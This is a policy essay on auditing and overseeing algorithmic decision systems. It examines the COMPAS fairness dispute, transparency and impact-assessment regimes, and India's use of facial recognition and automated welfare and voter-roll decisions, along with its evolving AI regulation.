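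In one experiment by Datta and colleagues, 500 simulated users visited websites about substance abuse and another 500 did nothing. Ads for a rehabilitation centre then made up about 16% of the ads the first group saw and none of those the second group saw. Google's Ad Settings page listed no interests for anyone. In another experiment, the simulated users all visited job websites and differed only in the gender they had entered on the Ad Settings page. Google showed two ads for a coaching service for "$200k+" jobs 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women. When the researchers repeated this experiment two months later, those ads had almost disappeared and the overall difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

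AdFisher, the researchers' tool, detected the effects of profiling that Google's settings page failed to show. The study is therefore better evidence for audits than Radhakrishnan and Sinha suggest when they write that the tool was unable to find any profiling. The researchers could not find the cause, however. They suspected that the rehabilitation centre was advertising to people who had visited its website, but they could not confirm this, and they did not know whether Google, the advertiser or some interaction between them had produced the gap in job ads. A regulator would need to know the cause before deciding whom to order to stop.

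The EU's Digital Services Act partly solves this problem. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. However, the platform pays the auditor, which may discourage harsh findings.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Radhakrishnan and Sinha use COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, as their example of a black box. They say it was twice as likely to give a high-risk rating to a black person "without a record for re-offending" as to a comparable white person. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* looked at whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended in the two years after COMPAS scored them, whereas the quoted wording suggests a comparison based on past records.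 Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants as low risk.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias. In its *Response to ProPublica*, it argues that these figures do not account for the different rates at which the two groups reoffended, and that the scores were equally accurate for both. ProPublica's own data give this some support, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk reoffended.

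Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 25 out of 100 in another. In each group, a program flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. It flags 50 people in the first group, 20 of them wrongly, or 40% of those who do not reoffend. It flags 25 people in the second group, 10 of them wrongly, or about 13% of those who do not reoffend. A judge may care most that a flag means the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged. Auditors can report both measures, but somebody else has to decide which matters more.

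*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had built its dataset. The mistake raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the error rates that caused the controversy.

COMPAS is also a poor example of a model too complex to understand. According to Rudin, experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if the company disclosed it. She reports that three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS does. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. A statistical audit would not correct individual files, so defendants would still need to see their own data.

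### Trade secrets and confidential access

The company behind a program like COMPAS may claim trade secrecy when an auditor asks to inspect it. Radhakrishnan and Sinha mention cryptographic commitments as one technical way around this. An operator fixes its decision rule in advance without revealing it, and can later prove that it applied the same rule to everyone. This would expose an operator that changed the rule for particular people, but not one that applied an unfair rule consistently.

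A more direct solution is to let experts see everything on condition that they keep it confidential. In *High-risk AI transparency*, Söderlund (2025) follows the legal scholar Frank Pasquale in calling this "qualified transparency". Söderlund argues that the AI Act implements it by giving oversight bodies broad access to information about AI systems. EU trade secrets law already allows companies to disclose secrets to public authorities where other rules require it. But Söderlund sees limits to this approach, because the Act relies mostly on providers to assess their own high-risk systems, national authorities have a very wide range of systems to supervise, and some models will remain hard to understand even with full access.

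Cofone and Strandburg would have operators disclose different information to different audiences, so an operator might publish its error rates but show its code only to regulators. If there were strong disparities between social groups, the operator would have to disclose more unless it could justify withholding the information. In the case of COMPAS, Northpointe would probably have had to justify its secrecy as soon as the error rates came out. This seems a sensible way to use outside audits, since they are good at finding disparities but poor at explaining them.

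### Impact assessments

Audits of deployed systems come too late for the first people affected. To judge harm before deployment, Radhakrishnan and Sinha recommend an impact assessment that the AI Now Institute, a research group then at New York University, had proposed for public agencies. The agency assesses its own system, which outside researchers also review. The agency also tells the public about the system, consults them on it, and gives people a way to challenge its decisions. Sinha and colleagues had listed similar steps in 2018, including special attention to vulnerable communities that may be unable to speak up in public proceedings.

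Canada already had a version of this when the 2020 brief came out. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, adopted in 2019, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire before they use a system and to publish the results. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, which provide the scale that the four questions lack. All but the lowest level require expert peer review, and at the two highest a human must make the final decision. However, the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and the directive does not require the human to reach the decision independently of the machine, whereas Sinha's standard would.

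Article 27 of the EU AI Act is narrower. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must set out who might be harmed and how, what human oversight there will be, and how people can complain. They must then report the results to the supervisory authority, but the article does not require outside review or public consultation. The postponement to December 2027 also applies to Article 27, so nobody yet knows how well it will work.

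### When to prohibit a system

Radhakrishnan and Sinha recommend prohibiting a black-box application when three conditions all hold: there is no clear evidence that an adequately transparent solution could be developed, decisions must rely on the application's predictions, and there is no reliable independent human review. This is narrower than their earlier statement that a yes to any of the four questions could lead to prohibition if no transparent solution existed. The narrower rule is better because the broad one could prohibit an opaque film recommender.

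Rudin suggests almost the opposite test. For certain high-stakes decisions, she would prohibit a black box when an interpretable model performs just as well. COMPAS would fail her test because the three-rule model performs just as well. Under Radhakrishnan and Sinha's wording, that model counts against a ban, although a regulator could still require the courts to switch to it. Rudin also offers a weaker option, requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. That would be an easy first step for any regulator, who could then check claims about the accuracy trade-off case by case.

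The two approaches conflict when a black box outperforms every interpretable model and nobody can review its decisions in time. For example, an autopilot based on a neural network might crash less often than any system that engineers can fully explain. Rudin's test would allow it. Radhakrishnan and Sinha's would prohibit it, because a pilot with two seconds to react can't work out the answer independently, and they make no exception for proven safety. Prohibition is hard to defend for an autopilot, since passengers need a safe flight far more than reasons, but much easier to defend for a welfare refusal, where the claimant may have a legal right to reasons. Radhakrishnan and Sinha come close to making this distinction when they say that prohibition is particularly appropriate where a lack of explanation would curtail due process.

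## Public-sector AI in India and the capacity to oversee it

When police scan a crowd with facial recognition, the people in it have no control over the software, and a mistake can lead to an arrest. Such a system would warrant closer scrutiny under Radhakrishnan and Sinha's questions. Sinha has also documented facial recognition more fully than any other Indian government use of AI. *Facial Recognition Technology in India* (Hickok, Bedi and colleagues, 2021), a report he co-wrote for the Centre for Internet and Society, surveyed systems run by police forces and other public bodies and found no uniform standards at state or national level.

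### Facial recognition

Facial recognition software turns a face into a numerical template and compares it with others. Police mostly use it for identification, which means searching a large database for one face. In Punjab, officers can photograph a suspect with a phone and search pictures of convicted offenders. In Chennai, software compares live camera footage with the state's criminal database and alerts the police when it finds a match. Hickok and colleagues also cite a newspaper report that Delhi's police screened the crowd at a prime ministerial rally in December 2019. One of the police's image sets was of "miscreants", a category nobody had formally defined.

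The National Crime Records Bureau, part of the home ministry, invited bids in 2019 for a national facial recognition system that would start with 10 million images and grow to 50 million. The bureau replaced the tender in 2020 and promised not to connect the system to street cameras. But the new tender added crime-scene images and video, and it dropped the list of databases the system would draw on.

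Other agencies use facial recognition for verification, comparing a person with a single stored template. In *The Landscape of Facial Recognition Technologies in India*, Sinha (2024) describes its use for boarding flights, confirming that pensioners are still alive and, in pilot projects, checking voters' identities. Telangana sought 17,500 devices capable of facial recognition for its food distribution programme. According to Global Voices' *India’s race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026), predictive policing and facial recognition at railway stations continued largely without sufficient legal protection as of April 2026.

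The legal basis for all this is thin. In *Puttaswamy* (2017), the Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right, which the state may restrict only under a law, for a legitimate aim and by proportionate means. When the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that no statute authorised the national system, the Bureau cited a cabinet note from 2009. Hickok and colleagues reply that cabinet approval is not a statute. Sinha repeated the point in 2024, and *Surveillance without statute*, a Bar and Bench legal column, takes the same view. They are probably right that no statute authorises scanning crowds. However, a 2022 Act that Sinha's survey doesn't mention lets police photograph people they arrest and lets the Bureau store and share the photographs. The government could argue that this covers searches of those photographs, although the Act doesn't mention facial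 recognition.

Even an accurate facial recognition system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose cameras scan 50,000 people at a rally, including 50 on a watchlist. The software recognises 90% of those on the list and wrongly matches 0.5% of everyone else. It flags 45 people correctly and about 250 wrongly, so roughly five out of six alerts are mistakes. Police could require a closer match, but Sinha points out that reducing false matches means missing more real ones.

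Delhi's police told the Internet Freedom Foundation in 2022 that they treated a similarity score above 80% as a positive match. The score measures how alike two images look to the software, not the probability that the match is right. Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Hickok and colleagues report that Muslims, Dalits and tribal communities make up about 39% of India's population but were 55% of prisoners awaiting trial in 2015. A database built from police records would probably overrepresent them.

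A person wrongly matched has no dedicated remedy, and she may never learn that police stopped her because of a match. Members of Parliament have learned little more by asking the government. In March 2020, one asked what it was doing about errors that could lead to action against innocent people, and the minister did not answer directly. In February 2021, others asked how many systems were in use and whether anyone had studied their accuracy. The minister replied that policing was a matter for the states and that the central government kept no such data.

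Independent human review would be fairly easy to add. A second officer could compare the two pictures without seeing the score, and police could then look for other evidence before acting. A search for missing children in Delhi gives some idea of the work involved. The software matched 10,617 children, but Hickok and colleagues report that only 3,202 of their identities had been verified, though the remaining matches were not necessarily wrong. When software fails to verify a pensioner's identity, the remedy is even simpler, because a clerk can compare her with her photograph. But an agency has to plan for this, and Sinha found little clarity about what would happen to voters whom the software failed to recognise in a 2023 pilot in Karnataka.

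### Ration cards and voter rolls

A family can also lose its subsidised food because of a wrong match. Telangana's Samagra Vedika system combines records from separate government databases into profiles of the state's residents, and officials have used it to find households they considered too well off for the subsidy. The best evidence about the system comes from a 2024 Al Jazeera investigation by Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi.

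Reporters found that Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food security cards between 2014 and 2019, and rejected 142,086 new applications, without giving notice. The software may not have caused every cancellation, and many of the households may not have been entitled to a card, but some clearly were. Bismillah Bee lost her subsidised food after the software recorded her husband, a rickshaw puller, as a car owner, apparently confusing him with a man who had a similar name. People in her position had to prove the software wrong, and the reporters found that officials often accepted the software's result over what people told them.

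In April 2022, the Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cancelled cards through field visits. By July, officials had processed 205,734 of the 491,899 applications they received and found 15,471 applicants eligible, or 7.5% of those processed. That rate cannot be generalized to all the cancelled cards, because the people who applied may differ from those who did not.

Under Sinha's standard, an official would have had to compare the owner's full name and address on the vehicle registration with those on the ration card before cancelling the card. An official who did this could not have concluded that her husband owned the car. At 15 minutes each, checking 1.86 million cards would take 465,000 hours, the work of about 58 full-time reviewers over five years. If each case instead needed a two-hour home visit, the state would need about 465 reviewers. A state government could manage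 either number, and the Court's order made officials do much of this work anyway, years after families had lost their rations.

Sinha describes a similar problem with voter rolls in *High Bar to Establish Identity in India's Elections Threatens Disenfranchisement* (2025). He traces earlier deletions in Telangana and other states largely to officials linking voter records to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number. Government records often contain misspelt names and old addresses, and he objects to treating such errors as signs of fraud. He cites the security researcher Srinivas Kodali, who went to court over the linking and warned that automated processes left people no way to contest a wrongful deletion.

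*Tensions Between Privacy and Transparency Re-emerge in India's Electoral Regulations* (Sinha, 2025) mainly discusses Bihar, where the Election Commission removed 6.5 million names from the electoral roll in 2025 on grounds such as death, migration or missing documents. Sinha reports that the roll had fallen from 78.9 million to 74.2 million by the end of the exercise. The dispute was mainly about paperwork, so it reveals little about AI, but it is relevant to the burden of proof and the giving of reasons. Sinha cites a 1995 judgment that required officials to give significant weight to a person's presence on the previous roll before questioning their citizenship. In August 2025, the Supreme Court told the Commission to publish the deleted names with the reason for each. A welfare department could likewise give its reason by letter when it cancels a card.

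### What Indian law offers the person affected

Someone in Bee's position can petition a High Court, which can overturn an unlawful decision. She can argue that the state gave no reasons, breached her privacy without a law authorising it, or acted disproportionately. Sinha's 2025 Scroll.in article, *India’s embrace of dangerous facial recognition technology is great for AI*, makes the proportionality argument about attendance and identity checks, which often have less intrusive alternatives. Courts have also shown some impatience with unchecked machine output. Nadkarni (2026) reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that on 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court set aside two tribunals' orders because they relied on precedents that an AI system had invented. But a family without food has little time or money for litigation.

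The Right to Information Act of 2005 is cheaper to use than the case law on reasons, and it goes further. Section 4(1)(d) requires public authorities to give the people affected the reasons for their administrative or quasi-judicial decisions, so on its face it covers a cancelled ration card. Anyone can also request records, and an authority normally has 30 days to reply. The Act has exemptions for security, police investigations and trade secrets, though an authority must disclose a trade secret if the larger public interest warrants it. Listed intelligence and security agencies fall largely outside the Act. An information commission can order disclosure but cannot restore a cancelled ration card.

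Since November 2025, the Act has also had a broader exemption for personal information. Previously, an official could withhold such information if it was unrelated to public activity or if disclosure would invade someone's privacy without justification. The new wording drops those conditions, although a separate clause still allows disclosure where the public interest outweighs the harm. A month earlier, Sinha had warned that public bodies use privacy selectively to avoid scrutiny. His example was the Election Commission, which cited voters' privacy when it refused to share polling-station footage, even though the electoral rolls, which list names, ages and addresses, remained public.

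That amendment came from the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, most of which is not yet in force. It takes full effect on 13 May 2027, according to Nadkarni. An organisation will then have to make sure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use the data to make a decision about someone. That duty fits Bee's case well. But the Act gives nobody a right to an explanation or to human review. Its rights of access and correction cover only data that a person has consented to share, so they may not help where a welfare department uses records the state already holds.

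The Act will do even less about police facial recognition. Its access and correction rights do not apply when police process data to prevent or investigate crime. In his article for Scroll.in, Sinha also criticizes section 17(2), which lets the central government exempt whole agencies on grounds such as security and public order. A wrongly identified suspect will therefore still depend mostly on the courts.

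### The 2025 guidelines and Sinha's criticism

India's IT ministry published its AI policy, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (MeitY, 2025), in November 2025. A committee the ministry had set up that July drafted the guidelines, which are not binding. Sinha (2025), in *India’s New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, thought they did little beyond giving the government a framework to present at an AI summit the following February.

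Sinha calls the guidelines "conspicuously light" on accountability and liability. The committee recommends graded liability based on what an organisation does, how risky that activity is and whether the organisation took due care. It also wants companies to publish transparency reports and handle complaints. But it leaves "clear liability regimes" for the government to develop later, and a graded scale does not by itself settle who should compensate a family when a department relies on a supplier's faulty match. Sinha's criticism is fair if he means the committee left out the details, but the committee did not ignore the subject.

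Sinha also says the plan relies on industry to regulate itself. This is mostly right, since the committee prefers voluntary commitments and advises regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy regimes". He gives less weight to the committee's caveats, which are that sector regulators keep their enforcement powers, sensitive uses may attract extra obligations, and some voluntary measures may later become mandatory. The AI Governance Group, which Sinha mentions alongside self-regulation, is a high-level body meant to coordinate government policy.

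On enforcement, Sinha finds only "homilies" about vigilant regulators. The committee says existing laws can deal with many of the risks if authorities enforce them promptly and consistently, but it admits India has limited regulatory capacity and no lead regulator for emerging technologies. It proposes an expert committee and technical help from the AI Safety Institute. The sector regulators it names oversee areas such as banking, securities, telecoms and competition, and none supervises a police force or a ration office, so the plan is weakest where the state uses AI.

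Finally, Sinha argues that the government sees AI as an extension of its digital public infrastructure, the shared systems that include Aadhaar and UPI payments. The committee also describes AI this way, and lists further integration among its medium-term goals. Sinha grants that this may help India influence AI policy abroad. But an error in one database can spread to every service connected to it, as happened with the vehicle records in Telangana. The same systems could also send people a notice and the reasons for a decision at very little cost.

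The guidelines are also weaker than Sinha's standard. They call for clear explanations only "to the extent technically feasible", which would exempt a model too complex to explain. Under post facto adequation, a human would have to do the analysis in place of such a model.

The government has a reasonable case for its approach. When the ministry released the guidelines, its secretary, S. Krishnan, described a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". The committee argues that AI can bring growth and make services available by voice in many Indian languages, and that heavy rules could hold back a young industry. It would rather amend particular laws as evidence of harm appears. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary, likewise puts innovation ahead of restraint. This approach makes more sense for a start-up with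 a new product than for a welfare department, whose claimants cannot switch to a competitor. It also depends on someone collecting the evidence of harm, which in Telangana fell largely to journalists and the people who went to court.

### Who would do the overseeing

To improve oversight, Sinha calls for trained reviewers who can overrule a system and supplier contracts that require explanations. Hickok and colleagues also recommend training for police who use facial recognition, clear measures of inaccuracy and misuse, and a way to obtain redress. Current practice falls short of these proposals. In Punjab, for example, officers could take training when they downloaded the app, and the state set up coordinating teams of four to six officers.

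Procurement is probably the quickest way to improve oversight, because a department can write conditions into its next tender without waiting for a new law. It could require error rates measured on Indian faces, a log of every match, and access for outside auditors. In 2020, by contrast, the crime records bureau removed a requirement to meet strict international standards. India already has a Comptroller and Auditor General who is independent of the ministries and has audited the agency that runs Aadhaar. That office could examine welfare algorithms if it had the technical staff.

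Oversight is further ahead in finance. According to Nadkarni, the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, published draft guidance on 24 June 2026 on how lenders should manage the risks of their models, including AI systems they buy from others. The Reserve Bank can do this because it already supervises lenders, whereas no comparable body supervises the state's own systems.

An appeal also helps only those who use it. For *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), Divya Ramesh and colleagues interviewed 29 financially stressed users of instant-loan apps in India. Many felt indebted to the platforms for lending to them at all. They accepted harsh terms, shared sensitive data and paid high fees, and they tended to blame themselves when things went wrong. The study is too small to show how common this is, and a loan differs from a benefit that the law guarantees.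 But someone who thinks of a ration card as a favour may be just as reluctant to complain. In Telangana, the state received only about one application for every four cards it had cancelled. Some of the families who did not apply will have been ineligible, but others may not have heard about the process or may have given up.

This is a strong argument for reviewing a decision before it takes effect, as Sinha's standard would require, because early review protects the claimant even if she never complains. It also suggests that an agency should review a random sample of its past refusals instead of waiting for appeals to reveal its mistakes.

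### A change of policy in 2026

The government has since moved away from the position that Sinha criticized. In December 2025, it told the upper house of Parliament that India did not yet need a single law on AI, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). On 11 June 2026, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India needed a new law because the Information Technology Act dates from 2000. In July, Krishnan said existing laws had coped with the early problems but India might need dedicated legislation as the risks evolved, according to Kumar's *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (2026).

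On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. According to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026), it would lay the foundation for a "techno-legal" framework, the government's term for combining legal rules with technical tools such as content labels. The paper is late, and on 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models.

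A new law would address Sinha's complaint that India was leaving AI to industry, but it might not help people like Bee. Vaishnaw said the paper would focus on AI safety and deepfakes, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Deepfakes were the one subject on which Sinha found the 2025 guidelines specific. Later in October, Vaishnaw called for human oversight across AI systems and their uses. This would do little for ration-card holders unless the law required an official to check the records before cancelling a card.
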